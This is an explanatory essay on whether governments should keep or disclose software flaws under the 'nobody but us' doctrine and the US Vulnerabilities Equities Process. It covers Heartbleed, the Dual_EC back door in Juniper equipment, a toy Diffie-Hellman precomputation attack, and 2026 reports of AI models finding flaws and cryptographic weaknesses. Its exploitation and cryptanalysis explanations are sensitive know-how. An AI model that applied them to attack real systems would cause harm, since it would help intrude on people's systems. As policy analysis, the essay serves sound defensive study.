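# "Nobody but us": keeping or disclosing software flaws when rivals' AI may find them too

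## Why one software flaw gives a government two conflicting interests

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software or hardware that someone can use to break its security. Most are ordinary programming mistakes. Companies look for them to repair them, criminals to steal, and intelligence agencies to read other people's messages. An agency that finds a flaw in a widely used product can help protect its own country by disclosing the flaw, which means telling the vendor (the company or group that maintains the product) so that the vendor can repair it for every user. Or the agency can retain the flaw, which means keeping it secret and using it to break into foreign computers and spy on other countries.

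When American officials judge that only their own side can exploit a flaw or method, they call it "nobody but us", or NOBUS, and consider it safe to keep secret. US agencies decide whether to disclose or retain a newly found flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). An "equity" is an agency's stake in what happens to the flaw.

### From a line of code to an unpatched server

Heartbleed, a software flaw that became public in April 2014, is a useful example because researchers documented nearly every stage of its history. The flaw was in OpenSSL, a free library of encryption code that web servers such as Apache and Nginx use to protect data passing between a site and its visitors. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues reconstructed that history and scanned the internet for machines that still had the flaw.

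On 31 December 2011 the OpenSSL developers added a small feature, Heartbeat, which lets one end of a connection check that the other end is still there. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. The new code never compared the stated length with the real one. An attacker could therefore send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back those few bytes followed by whatever lay next to them in the server's memory. That might include passwords or the private keys that a site uses to prove its identity. OpenSSL released the feature on 14 March 2012, and nobody reported the flaw for two years.

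During those two years Heartbleed was a zero-day, a flaw that the vendor does not know about and for which no patch (a corrected version of the code) exists. The zero is the number of days the vendor has had to fix it. Zero-days are valuable because even people who keep their systems up to date will have a hard time repelling an attack that uses one (Buchanan, *Nobody But Us*, 2017).

To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code or a technique that takes advantage of it. The exploit for Heartbleed was almost trivial, a single malformed message. Other flaws take weeks of skilled work to exploit, or give an attacker only part of what they want, so the attacker has to combine several flaws. A successful exploit often lets the attacker run more code on the machine. Buchanan explains that they can then record what the user types, watch the screen, make themselves hard to remove,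 and spread to other computers on the network.

Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found Heartbleed on 21 March 2014, and Google repaired its own servers the same day. Google told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. On 2 April a Finnish security firm, Codenomicon, independently found the same flaw and then reported it to Finland's National Cyber Security Centre. When the OpenSSL team learned that two groups had found the flaw, they decided to release a patch, which came out on 7 April. The patch added a simple check that discards any heartbeat message whose stated length exceeds its real length.

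The orderly way to disclose a flaw is called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately, gives it time to write a patch, and publishes the details only when users can protect themselves. Heartbleed's disclosure was rather disorderly. The web company CloudFlare heard about the flaw a day before OpenSSL did, Red Hat and Debian (which distribute versions of the Linux operating system) had less than 24 hours' notice, and Cisco and Juniper, whose equipment runs much of the internet, had none. *Project Glasswing* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, was more orderly. It announced a large batch of flaws that the company's model had found, but for many of those still without a fix it gave only a cryptographic hash of the details. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. Nobody can work back from it to the text, but Anthropic can later use it to prove that it had the text on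 that date.

Once a flaw is public or has a patch, security people call it an n-day, and it still works against every machine that has not been updated. This stage can last far longer than the one before it. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular were initially vulnerable to Heartbleed. Two days after the announcement, 11% still were. Repairs levelled off after about two weeks, and 3% remained vulnerable nearly two months after the announcement. Patching also did not undo earlier thefts. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates (the documents that vouch for a site's keys) within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old private key, so the new certificate did not protect them if that key had been stolen.

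In November 2020, more than six years after the patch for Heartbleed, Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, still listed 204,878 systems as open to the flaw (Kopriva, 2020, *Heartbleed, BlueKeep and other vulnerabilities that didn't disappear*). Shodan's counts are rough, but Kopriva checked a small sample of its results for various flaws by hand and mostly agreed with them.

Attackers acted faster than many owners of affected systems. Durumeric and colleagues detected attempts to exploit Heartbleed from almost 700 sources, beginning less than 24 hours after the announcement. They found no attempts in traffic recorded before the announcement. This is some evidence that nobody had exploited the flaw earlier, but the recordings came from only four sites, and a spy agency that knew about the flaw would probably have used it sparingly and on chosen targets.

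Within days of Heartbleed's disclosure, Bloomberg News reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying, had known of the flaw for at least two years and had used it regularly. The White House and the Director of National Intelligence both denied it (Healey, 2016, *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*), and no public evidence has disproved their denials. If an agency had found Heartbleed in 2012, it would have had two years of access to the memory of servers all over the world. During that time, Google, Yahoo, Wikipedia, Netflix and at least 40 more of the hundred most visited websites would have been open to anyone else who found the flaw.

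### Separate machines, then shared ones

Governments did not always face this choice. Buchanan begins with two cipher machines from the Second World War, the German Enigma and the American SIGABA. Both were electromechanical machines that scrambled messages with rotors, and each side guarded its own closely. American commanders could send SIGABA only to places where their troops could protect it, and the troops had orders to destroy the machines before an enemy could capture them. The Allies captured an Enigma, which helped them read German messages. They could use what they learned about Enigma without having to leave SIGABA any weaker, so one team could attack the German machine while another strengthened the American one.

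Healey notes that for much of the Cold War the Soviet Union used its own communications technology, so breaking it put no American company or power station at risk. The internet ended that separation. Governments everywhere now run the same operating systems, terrorists carry the same phones as everyone else, and the same core routers (the machines that direct internet traffic) carry everyone's messages. Buchanan gives the example of a foreign military that uses Windows, as much of the US government does. If American spies leave a flaw in Windows open to get into that military's computers, the US government's computers stay vulnerable too.

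A patch does not resolve the conflict, because a vendor cannot in practice repair one side's copies and leave the other's broken. Anyone could download OpenSSL's patch for Heartbleed, for example. A few weeks later, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that "fixing us means fixing them" and that leaving them vulnerable means leaving us vulnerable (*Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, 2014). He was writing about American policy, but any country that uses the same products is in the same position.

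Some flaws create little or no conflict. If an American agency found a flaw in the Russian S-400 air defence missile system, Healey observes, it could keep the secret without exposing anybody at home. A flaw in a firewall (a device that filters network traffic) made by the Chinese company TopSec would create almost as little conflict, since few Americans use TopSec firewalls. A reader who commented on Schneier's essay reasoned similarly that the conflict would ease if China moved its government to its own operating system. The conflict is inherent for common products, though, and most of the interesting targets use them.

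Schneier argues that the United States and its allies have more to lose from an open flaw than China or Russia, and much more than North Korea, because so much of their infrastructure, intellectual property and personal wealth depends on computers. If he is right, leaving open a flaw that American and Chinese spy agencies could use equally well puts the United States at greater risk than China.

### One agency with two missions

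The NSA has both interests. In a 2019 flyer, it described itself as home to America's "codemakers and codebreakers" and its two missions as "interconnected". The codebreaking mission, signals intelligence, is to intercept adversaries' communications or break into their systems to gather information they want to keep secret. The other mission, now called cybersecurity, is to protect American national security information and systems from theft or damage. A zero-day in Windows is useful to the codebreakers for as long as the cybersecurity staff do nothing about it.

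According to the NSA's website, its protective mission covers national security systems, the companies that supply the military, and the security of weapons. Most hospitals, banks and electricity companies run the same software but fall outside that list, so other parts of the government have to speak for them. Healey puts the departments of Commerce, the Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security on the defensive side, and the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and law enforcement on the side that uses flaws, though Homeland Security also has law enforcement agencies of its own. Until 2010 the defensive departments had no formal way to be heard. The NSA weighed the intelligence it would gain or lose, and its director decided.

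Agencies disagree internally as well as with each other. Buchanan quotes David Aitel, a former NSA security scientist, who called the problem "a fractal". Aitel said the government cannot agree on it, nor can the Defense Department, and within that department the NSA "cannot agree with itself".

A government has good reasons both to keep flaws secret and to disclose them. According to Buchanan, the NSA buys zero-days from outside sellers, and it has intercepted the crash reports that Windows computers send over the internet, hoping they would point to flaws nobody else had noticed. Stuxnet, the malicious code that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, used at least five zero-days by Buchanan's count and four by Schneier's. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, argued for keeping some flaws for more routine work in the White House's 2017 *Improving and Making the Vulnerability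 Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*. Exploits, he wrote, help the government work out who was behind an attack, collect evidence of crimes and investigate intrusions. He thought that disclosing every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because other governments and criminals would keep exploiting flaws.

Schneier had rejected that comparison three years earlier, arguing that repairing flaws makes one's own country safer, which giving up a weapon ordinarily does not. He thought the government should fix "almost all" of the flaws it finds, and Joyce thought that withholding all of them would be irresponsible. So they disagree mostly about how many flaws to keep secret, and which ones.

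A disclosed flaw keeps some of its value to spies because targets who do not update their systems remain exposed, as the servers left unpatched long after Heartbleed was disclosed suggest. An agency that keeps a flaw secret may still lose exclusive use of it. Each time the agency uses the flaw, the target may notice, study the attack and use the same flaw against somebody else. Another party may also find the flaw independently.

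NOBUS is supposed to deal with that last danger. According to Buchanan, the United States has tried to close off every method of interception except those so complex, hard or inaccessible that only it can use them. If only the United States can exploit a flaw, the conflict disappears, because leaving the flaw open exposes Americans only to their own government. But an agency has only partial knowledge of what the Chinese or Russian services have found, so it has to guess whether they have found the same flaw.

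Joyce and Schneier made different guesses about how often separate searches find the same flaws. Joyce thought it unlikely that American disclosures would close the same holes that adversaries were using, given how little the government can see of their searches. Schneier thought that when one person finds a flaw, another probably soon will or recently has. His example was Heartbleed, which went unreported for two years before two independent discoveries that Durumeric and colleagues date twelve days apart. The coincidence is striking, but a single case is weak evidence about flaws in general.

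In 2026 it became harder to guess whether a rival would find the same flaw. In April Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for tight security, for 27 years. In August the Chinese company Zhipu reported 2,436 flaws that its own model had found across 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). In November OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (2026) described a single run that confirmed 948 flaws in the core of Linux, each of which would let an ordinary user take over the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, which *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts at roughly $1,280 a flaw.

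The case for keeping a flaw secret under NOBUS depends on nobody else having it. Developers in rival countries can now use AI models to search the same widely used software. Can an agency still expect that nobody else will find the flaw, and for how long?

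## What makes a flaw usable by only one side

Some flaws take more than knowledge to exploit, and the best-known defence of NOBUS starts from that fact. Buchanan quotes remarks by Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, that the Washington Post published in October 2013. Hayden said officials see a flaw "through a different lens" if exploiting it takes substantial computing power or some other rare resource, because they then have to judge who else could do it. His example was a flaw that weakens encryption but takes "four acres" of Cray supercomputers in the basement to exploit. Hayden would call that flaw NOBUS. He said the NSA is "not ethically or legally compelled to try to patch" it, and may try to exploit it to keep Americans safe.

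Hayden's test is demanding because he supposes that a rival already knows about the flaw and asks whether the rival could use it.

Buchanan uses the term NOBUS more widely, to describe a general approach to signals intelligence that NSA staff sometimes name but more often follow without naming. He finds it in the NSA's work on encryption, software flaws, internet cables and legal demands to technology companies. On his account, rivals may know roughly what the NSA can do, as long as they cannot do it too.

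His examples depend on four different advantages: computing power, a secret key, privileged access to networks or companies, and knowledge or skill. Some are more reliable than others, and they fail in different ways.

### Computing power

Diffie-Hellman key exchange lets two computers agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper hears every message. Both computers use the same large prime number p and the same starting number g, which anyone may know. One computer picks a secret number a and sends the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The other picks b and sends the remainder for g^b. Each then raises the number it received to its own secret power and again takes the remainder after dividing by p. Both get the remainder for g^(ab), which becomes their key. The eavesdropper needs a or b to get that key. Working back from a remainder to the secret power is called the discrete logarithm problem,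 and nobody has published a fast way to solve it on an ordinary computer when p is large.

The weakness is that an attacker can do most of the work before anyone sends a message. In a toy example with p = 1019 and g = 2, the attacker first makes a short table that gives some small primes as powers of 2. The prime 2 is 2^1, and 5 is 2^10, because 1024 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 1019. A little more arithmetic gives 17 as 2^48.

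Now somebody sends 552. Its factors 3 and 23 are missing from the table, so the attacker doubles it to 1104, which leaves a remainder of 85, or 5 × 17. Multiplying numbers adds their powers, so 85 is 2^(10+48), or 2^58. Undoing the doubling subtracts 1, so the sender's secret is 57. When somebody else using the same prime sends 722, the attacker reuses the table and finds the secret in seconds. Doubling 722 leaves 425, or 5 × 5 × 17, so the secret is 10 + 10 + 48 − 1, or 67.

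Real systems have used 1,024-bit primes, which are more than 300 digits long, and the table for one of those is enormous. But the attack has the same two stages, and the one that takes more computation depends only on the prime. If every server had its own prime, an attacker would have to repeat that stage for each server. In practice, Buchanan notes, many of the world's Diffie-Hellman systems use the same prime.

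Buchanan cites an estimate from *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), by David Adrian, Alex Halderman, Nadia Heninger and others, that a supercomputer able to crack one such prime a year would cost several hundred million dollars. Cracking one prime would open two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks, the encrypted links that connect offices and remote staff. Cracking a second would open about a fifth of the encryption that commonly protects web traffic.

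Nobody outside the NSA knows whether it built such a machine. Buchanan points out that the agency could afford to, with a budget above $10 billion and more than $250 million a year for BULLRUN, its programme for defeating encryption. Halderman and Heninger think this kind of attack fits leaked descriptions of the NSA's decryption system "better than any competing explanation". This evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong.

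A rival would need the money, the engineers and intercepted traffic to decrypt. A cost of a few hundred million dollars keeps out criminals and small states, but it seems unlikely to keep out China. Buchanan concedes that foreign agencies hide their supercomputing. Even in the standard example of NOBUS, a few others may therefore be able to exploit the flaw.

The advantage usually shrinks gradually as computers get cheaper and software makers switch to longer primes. Outsiders can follow some of this because academic teams publish their records for factoring and discrete logarithms. Nearly all public-key cryptography in use was based on those two problems when UC San Diego's *New Record Set for Cracking Encryption Keys* reported one such record. A better method of attack is more dangerous because it can suddenly reduce the computation needed, and its inventor may keep it secret.

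### A secret key

An agency can also plant a weakness that only the holder of a secret number can use. Buchanan's example is Dual_EC_DRBG, which generates the random-looking numbers that encryption software uses to make its keys. Anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys.

Dual_EC uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Such points can be added together, so a computer can easily multiply one by a whole number, but nobody has published a practical way to reverse the multiplication on a well-chosen curve. In each round, the generator multiplies both P and Q by a secret number r. It releases most of the horizontal coordinate of r × Q as its "random" output and keeps the horizontal coordinate of r × P as its next secret.

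Suppose that whoever chose the constants knows a number d for which P = d × Q. That person sees the output, fills in the few missing digits by trial and error, and recovers r × Q. Multiplying by d gives

d × (r × Q) = r × (d × Q) = r × P,

which is the generator's next secret. From there the eavesdropper can predict everything the generator will produce. Anyone without d would first have to solve the elliptic-curve version of the discrete logarithm problem.

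Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson described this possible back door at a cryptography conference in 2007. Dual_EC passed Hayden's test in a way that few flaws do, because people who learned about the weakness from their talk still couldn't use it without the key.

The NSA needed unusual influence to get the generator into products. According to Buchanan, the agency became "sole editor" of the specification, and the US government's validation programme then certified the design as secure. The NSA also reportedly paid the security company RSA $10 million to use it in some products. Buchanan doubts that companies would have trusted a Russian or Iranian standard in the same way.

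Unexplained constants do not prove a back door. The NSA also supplied the seeds, or starting values, behind the curves in ECDSA, a widely used standard for digital signatures, without explaining its choice. Cryptographers speculated about them for decades. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) traced the seeds to timestamps, an innocent explanation.

Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, became the test of whether a secret key keeps a back door exclusive. Its customers included AT&T, Verizon, NATO, the US government and many foreign organisations that would interest the NSA. Buchanan, drawing on technical work by Stephen Checkoway and colleagues and by the cryptographer Matthew Green, says someone changed Juniper's code in 2008, making it vulnerable to the Dual_EC back door. Buchanan thinks the NSA was probably responsible. He cites its apparent hold over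 the standard, leaked documents about using "co-operative relationships" with industry to weaken encryption, and its broad remit for collecting information. Juniper denies acting at the NSA's direction.

In 2012 someone else, quite likely a foreign intelligence service, changed the code again. It replaced Juniper's Q, which was not the one published in the standard, with its own. The intruder had not discovered d, but it presumably knew the secret number that matched its new Q. Green wrote that the intruders "merely had to re-key the existing back door's lock". They could now decrypt the traffic, and the old key would no longer have worked on the altered products. Less than two years later, the same group or another added a fixed password that gave complete control of the equipment.

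The intruder took over the back door without breaking the mathematics behind it. They needed only a way into Juniper's code, because the original builder had already installed a generator in which changing one constant changed who could listen. A secret-key advantage can also end if someone steals the key or learns to solve the mathematical problem that protects it.

### Privileged access

The United States is also well placed to intercept internet traffic. According to a leaked NSA estimate, about 90% of the world's internet traffic crossed the country, at least before 2013. Most traffic between South American countries passed through Miami, because old telephone pricing had made that the cheap route. Britain, a member of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, hosts most of the high-capacity cables across the Atlantic.

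American companies also store much of the world's email, and American law can compel them to hand it over. Under its PRISM programme, the NSA collected messages and files on particular targets from Microsoft, Google, Apple and others. Buchanan writes that PRISM contributed to one in seven NSA reports and officials cited it 1,477 times in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2012.

To match this advantage, a rival would need its own cables, landing stations and globally popular companies, which no agency can acquire quickly. This is probably the most durable of the four advantages, but it has little to do with disclosing flaws, because access to a cable that lands in Cornwall is not a software flaw that a vendor could patch.

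Encryption weakens this advantage more than rivals do. If only the sender and recipient hold the keys, nobody tapping a cable along the route can read the messages, and the company has little to hand over. The US government got little information when it served a secret legal demand on the company behind the messaging app Signal. The agency can still often see who contacted whom.

### Knowledge, and why an ordinary zero-day is different

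Buchanan also counts knowledge as an American advantage, such as the discovery of a software flaw "that an adversary is unlikely to find". This kind of advantage matters most for the equities process because such flaws are so useful. He cites a rule of thumb from the cryptographer Adi Shamir that attackers usually bypass cryptography rather than break it. For example, breaking into a phone to read its messages is often easier than decrypting them in transit.

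But a typical zero-day fails Hayden's test. Exploiting Heartbleed took only one malformed message, not acres of computers, a secret number or access to a cable. If an agency had known about the flaw in 2012, its only advantage would have been that others did not.

Calling such a flaw NOBUS is therefore a prediction that no rival has already found it and that none will find it while the agency is using it. Buchanan covers both flaws that only the agency will find and flaws that only it can exploit when he writes of those the NSA thinks it alone "will discover or can exploit". The two kinds call for different evidence. For a 1,024-bit prime, an analyst can estimate the cost of the attack and compare it with what China spends on computing. The analyst can't do a similar calculation for a flaw in Windows. Without knowing where Chinese researchers are looking and how good they are, the analyst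 can only use general figures for how often two searches find the same flaw.

An agency that relies on a computing advantage also has to forecast what its rivals can do, since outsiders can't see a foreign agency's machines. But it is more likely to find out if it is wrong, because a rival that wants to decrypt a large part of the internet has to buy a great deal of hardware and electricity, which other spies may notice. Finding a software flaw may take only one researcher and a laptop, and a rival that finds one has every reason to keep quiet, so an agency that already knows about the flaw can go on believing for years that no one else does.

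Between these extremes, the skill needed to exploit a flaw gives some protection. A flaw may be so hard to exploit that a rival who knows about it still needs months of work. The agency should treat this protection as a delay, which gets shorter as AI models improve at writing exploits.

### Buchanan's case that the approach was failing

Buchanan concluded in 2017 that "the era of Nobody But Us is ending". He thought rivals were catching up, and his main examples were Juniper and the Shadow Brokers, who published NSA hacking tools, including one that the agency had reportedly used for five years. Jake Williams, a former NSA operator, said of the Juniper case that the NOBUS argument could be dropped "forever", and elsewhere that American agencies were "no longer the only game in town".

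He also blamed encryption that software switches on by default, which makes tapped cables less useful. He thought these methods were too fragile to survive the publicity they were getting. The NSA warned in internal documents that an adversary could escape surveillance just by learning which systems the agency can break, without knowing how. Police use made secrecy harder still, because the methods could be questioned in court. The FBI dropped some hacking cases to avoid revealing its methods to defendants.

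These are good reasons to doubt NOBUS, but they do not all show rivals matching American ability. The Juniper intruder reused somebody else's back door, and the Shadow Brokers published tools they had not written. Both cases are better evidence that the United States struggles to control its methods. For an agency deciding whether to leave a flaw open, that may be as bad as rivals matching its ability, but it would need a different remedy.

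Someone defending the approach could reply that some methods against hard targets are still out of rivals' reach. A method that depends on a particular cable, an agent with physical access to a device, or years of work on one unusual system does not become available to everyone just because Chinese hackers have improved. Buchanan expected NOBUS methods to become scarcer without disappearing, allowed that the NSA might have invented new ones in secret, and advised saving them for the most important uses. He also noted that many leaked CIA tools needed physical access to the target's device. The reply works for methods that pass Hayden's test, but it hardly applies to a flaw in a popular web browser that anyone can download and study.

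### Can AI shrink the four acres?

AI models have started to find better methods of attack, which can make a supercomputer unnecessary. This could weaken exclusivity based on computing power, which looked fairly safe from AI until 2026 because access to a language model does not give an attacker a supercomputer.

On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and had come through two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and $100,000 to find a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that halves the effective key length. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a 67-million-fold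 reduction. The researcher guiding the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

The larger versions of HAWK remained harder to break. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, put HAWK-512's security after the attack at no more than 108 bits, and speculatively as low as 81, against a target of 128. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so even 81 bits is far beyond the reach of ordinary attackers. According to Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, no deployed product used HAWK, and its designers withdrew it from the competition.

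Anthropic's other main result concerned AES, the cipher that protects most stored files and web traffic. The model sped up the best attack on a weakened, seven-round version by 200 to 800 times. The real cipher has at least ten rounds, and even the weakened version remains safe in practice, because the attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. Aumasson found it more telling that the model found no stronger attack.

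In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), Green, who had analysed the Juniper back door, gave a reason to expect this pattern. Ciphers like AES, in which both sides share one key, scramble data in deliberately messy ways that leave little structure to exploit. Public-key methods such as Diffie-Hellman need a tidy mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and hard in the other. People have found only a handful of suitable problems, and Green thinks too few researchers have studied them to rule out better attacks. He also noticed that in the HAWK attack, the model applied familiar tools more thoroughly than anyone had before and used no new mathematics.

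Chinese models are doing similar work. *Practical cryptanalysis with MiniMax's latest Internal Model* (MiniMax, 2026) describes attacks on several old NIST candidates, including LOCKER, an encryption scheme that had no known practical attack. The model shrank the main table of numbers used in the calculation from 42 petabytes, which would fill a data centre's disks, to 58 megabytes, which would fit on a phone. It then recovered the secret in two seconds. LOCKER never became a standard, but the result shows how an attack can stop needing a huge amount of hardware.

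MiniMax also reported solving dozens of public challenge problems based on the mathematics behind public-key cryptography, hundreds to tens of thousands of times faster than the best earlier programs. Nobody has reported a similar speedup against 1,024-bit Diffie-Hellman. A ten-thousandfold speedup would reduce the cost of a $300 million machine to $30,000, which most governments and many criminals could afford.

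The ability is also publicly available. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) relays results from a benchmark of 191 tasks. Five models, including the Chinese GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, each broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes that already had known practical attacks. Each also broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes that had no known practical attacks.

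Most of these successes are against designs that few people use or that experts had not studied closely. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes an AI system that found failures in eight published constructions. Every failure was in how the designers had used a hard mathematical problem, not in the problem itself. Roberta Faux, head of cryptography at the security company Arqit, told Live Science that the interesting prospect was competent analysis of the "several thousand ciphers nobody ever had the human-hours to examine" (*AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption*). An agency that relies on a weakness in one of those obscure ciphers should not expect to be the only one that knows about it for long.

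In December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, using unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, which on 2 December urged organisations to move quickly to NIST's newer post-quantum standards. The weaknesses do not affect those standards, and the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

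According to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), the New York Times reported that the weakness is in a version of elliptic-curve cryptography and can be exploited without a quantum computer. Without seeing the methods, outsiders cannot tell how much computing an attack would need, or whether it would also expose a key like the one behind Dual_EC. It is also unclear how independently the two companies found the weakness. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in October and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November.

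AI therefore threatens exclusivity based on computing power by turning it into the weaker kind. Once a clever method replaces the supercomputer, the holder's advantage depends on others not having thought of the method. Relying on that advantage means forecasting their research, just as with a zero-day. The companies seem to see it this way, as they pointed out in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

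Three months earlier, the AI Frontiers guest commentary *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) had predicted that a government told of such a discovery might swear the lab to secrecy. The American government instead warned people to change their systems, although the details stayed secret. Its spies could still benefit from the discovery, because new encryption cannot protect messages already recorded. The commentary notes that intelligence agencies are widely believed to be storing encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later.

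## How the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw

Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, an American agency is supposed to review a flaw with other departments rather than judge alone whether a rival will find it too. The current rules are in the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), known as the charter. The aim is to disclose flaws unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using them for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

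### From the NSA to the White House

In 2008 President George W. Bush ordered officials to write a joint plan for using offensive cyber capabilities to defend American systems. The plan recommended an equities process for deciding whether to disclose flaws. A group led by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, then wrote a policy that took effect on 16 February 2010. Healey recounts that the policy gave departments such as Homeland Security a formal say for the first time, but the NSA handled the paperwork and chaired the board that made the final decision.

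For the next few years the policy had little effect. A former White House official told Healey that it was "dormant" and that the NSA kept reviewing flaws without formally including anyone else. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, gave a similar account in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. He said the NSA followed the policy internally but did not bring its reviews to the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy.

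Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance changed this. In December 2013, a review group appointed by Obama recommended that NSC staff manage the process and that the government generally get zero-days patched quickly. The group would have allowed only rare, brief exceptions for high-priority intelligence. Obama accepted the advice in January 2014, but the new policy was classified.

The public learned of the process when the Director of National Intelligence's office denied that the NSA had known about the Heartbleed flaw and said the government had a process "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". On 28 April 2014 Daniel published nine questions that officials ask about each flaw. EPIC's *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, an overview by an American privacy group, reproduces them. They include how widely people use the product, how much harm an adversary could do,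 how badly the government needs the intelligence, and how likely it is that somebody else will find the flaw. Another is whether the government could use the flaw for a short time before disclosing it. Daniel also took over as chair of the board, so the NSA no longer had the final say.

The 2010 policy was secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for it in July 2014, and the government released a heavily redacted copy in September 2015 and a fuller one in January 2016. In November 2017 the White House replaced the policy with the current charter and published all of the charter except one annex.

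### One flaw's path through the charter

Suppose an NSA researcher finds a flaw in a firewall that thousands of American companies use. Under the U.S. government's charter for disclosure decisions, the flaw enters review if it is not publicly known and is "newly discovered", meaning the government learned of it after 16 February 2010. Agencies may submit flaws the government learned of earlier but do not have to.

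A flaw counts as publicly known if the vendor is aware of it, even if nobody else is. That makes sense because the process is mainly for deciding whether to tell the vendor. Under this rule, if the firewall's maker already knows about the flaw but has not fixed it, the NSA can use it without asking the board.

If the flaw passes both tests, the NSA submits a description of it, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. It must do so "as soon as is practicable", with no fixed deadline.

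The submission goes to the process's secretariat, which is also at the NSA. The secretariat circulates submissions, keeps the records and writes an annual report. Its staff are supposed to be neutral, though they work under the authority of the Secretary of Defense. They notify a contact at every member agency within one business day of acknowledging the submission.

Any agency with a stake in the firewall then has five business days to agree or disagree with the NSA's recommendation. The Treasury, for example, might object to keeping the flaw secret because banks use the firewall. If an agency disagrees, the NSA's experts have seven business days to reach a consensus with it. If they can't agree, the participants write up options for the Equities Review Board.

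The board meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent, and has ten members:

- the Office of Management and Budget
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the Treasury
- the State Department
- the Justice Department, including the FBI
- the Department of Homeland Security, including the Secret Service
- the Energy Department
- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the military's Cyber Command
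- the Commerce Department
- the CIA

The NSA's codebreakers and its staff who protect American systems both take part. The board tries to agree and votes if it can't. The charter does not specify what majority a vote needs.

The members can also choose an option between full disclosure and full secrecy. They can tell some firewall owners how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, limit how American agencies use it, warn allied governments in secret, or inform the vendor by "indirect means", a term the charter does not explain.

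An agency that loses the vote has five business days to contest the decision. The dispute then goes up through the NSC's ordinary committees. Under the 2014 rules, according to Healey, disputes went from the deputies to the heads of departments and, if necessary, to the president. If the board has voted to disclose, the vendor isn't told about the flaw until the appeal is over.

Once the decision to disclose is final, the agency that submitted the flaw tells the vendor, within seven business days if possible. It is also supposed to follow up, so that the board can judge whether the vendor has done enough. If the vendor ignores the warning or acts too slowly, the government can look for other ways to protect users.

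The process can take about nine weeks, even if nobody appeals, and the vendor still has to write the patch. Notice, replies and talks can take 13 business days, and a flaw that just misses a monthly meeting may wait four more weeks. Appeals add five business days and release adds seven. By comparison, the second team to find Heartbleed did so 12 days after the first. However, the board can move much faster when everyone agrees, and the charter lets agencies warn anyone under active attack without waiting for the board.

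If the board keeps the flaw secret, it has to reconsider every year until the government discloses the flaw, the public learns of it or something else removes the danger. Under the 2010 policy, Healey found, an agency that had won permission to keep a flaw never had to ask again. An agency that sees somebody else exploiting a retained flaw must report it immediately, and discussions have to start by the next business day.

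The emergency rule helps only if somebody notices the attack. A foreign intelligence service that uses the firewall flaw against a few carefully chosen companies may go undetected through several yearly reviews.

### What the board weighs

An annex to the charter lists about two dozen questions for the board to consider, in four groups. The first group covers defence: how widely people use the product, how much they rely on it, what an attacker could do with the flaw and whether anything else protects them. The second covers the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations and law enforcement. The last two cover the damage to relations with industry and with other countries if they learned the government had known about the flaw.

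One question in the public text is much the same as the NOBUS question, though the text never uses the term. The board has to ask how likely it is that "threat actors will discover or acquire knowledge of this vulnerability". "Acquire" makes the question broader than rediscovery, because a rival could also steal the flaw, buy it or notice an American attack that uses it. The board separately considers what access an attacker would need, which is closer to Hayden's test of whether others could exploit a flaw they knew about. For the firewall, the answer might be that an attacker needs only an internet connection.

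Under the charter, the board should consider near-term conditions as well as present ones. A flaw that no rival is likely to find today may be easy to find before the next yearly review.

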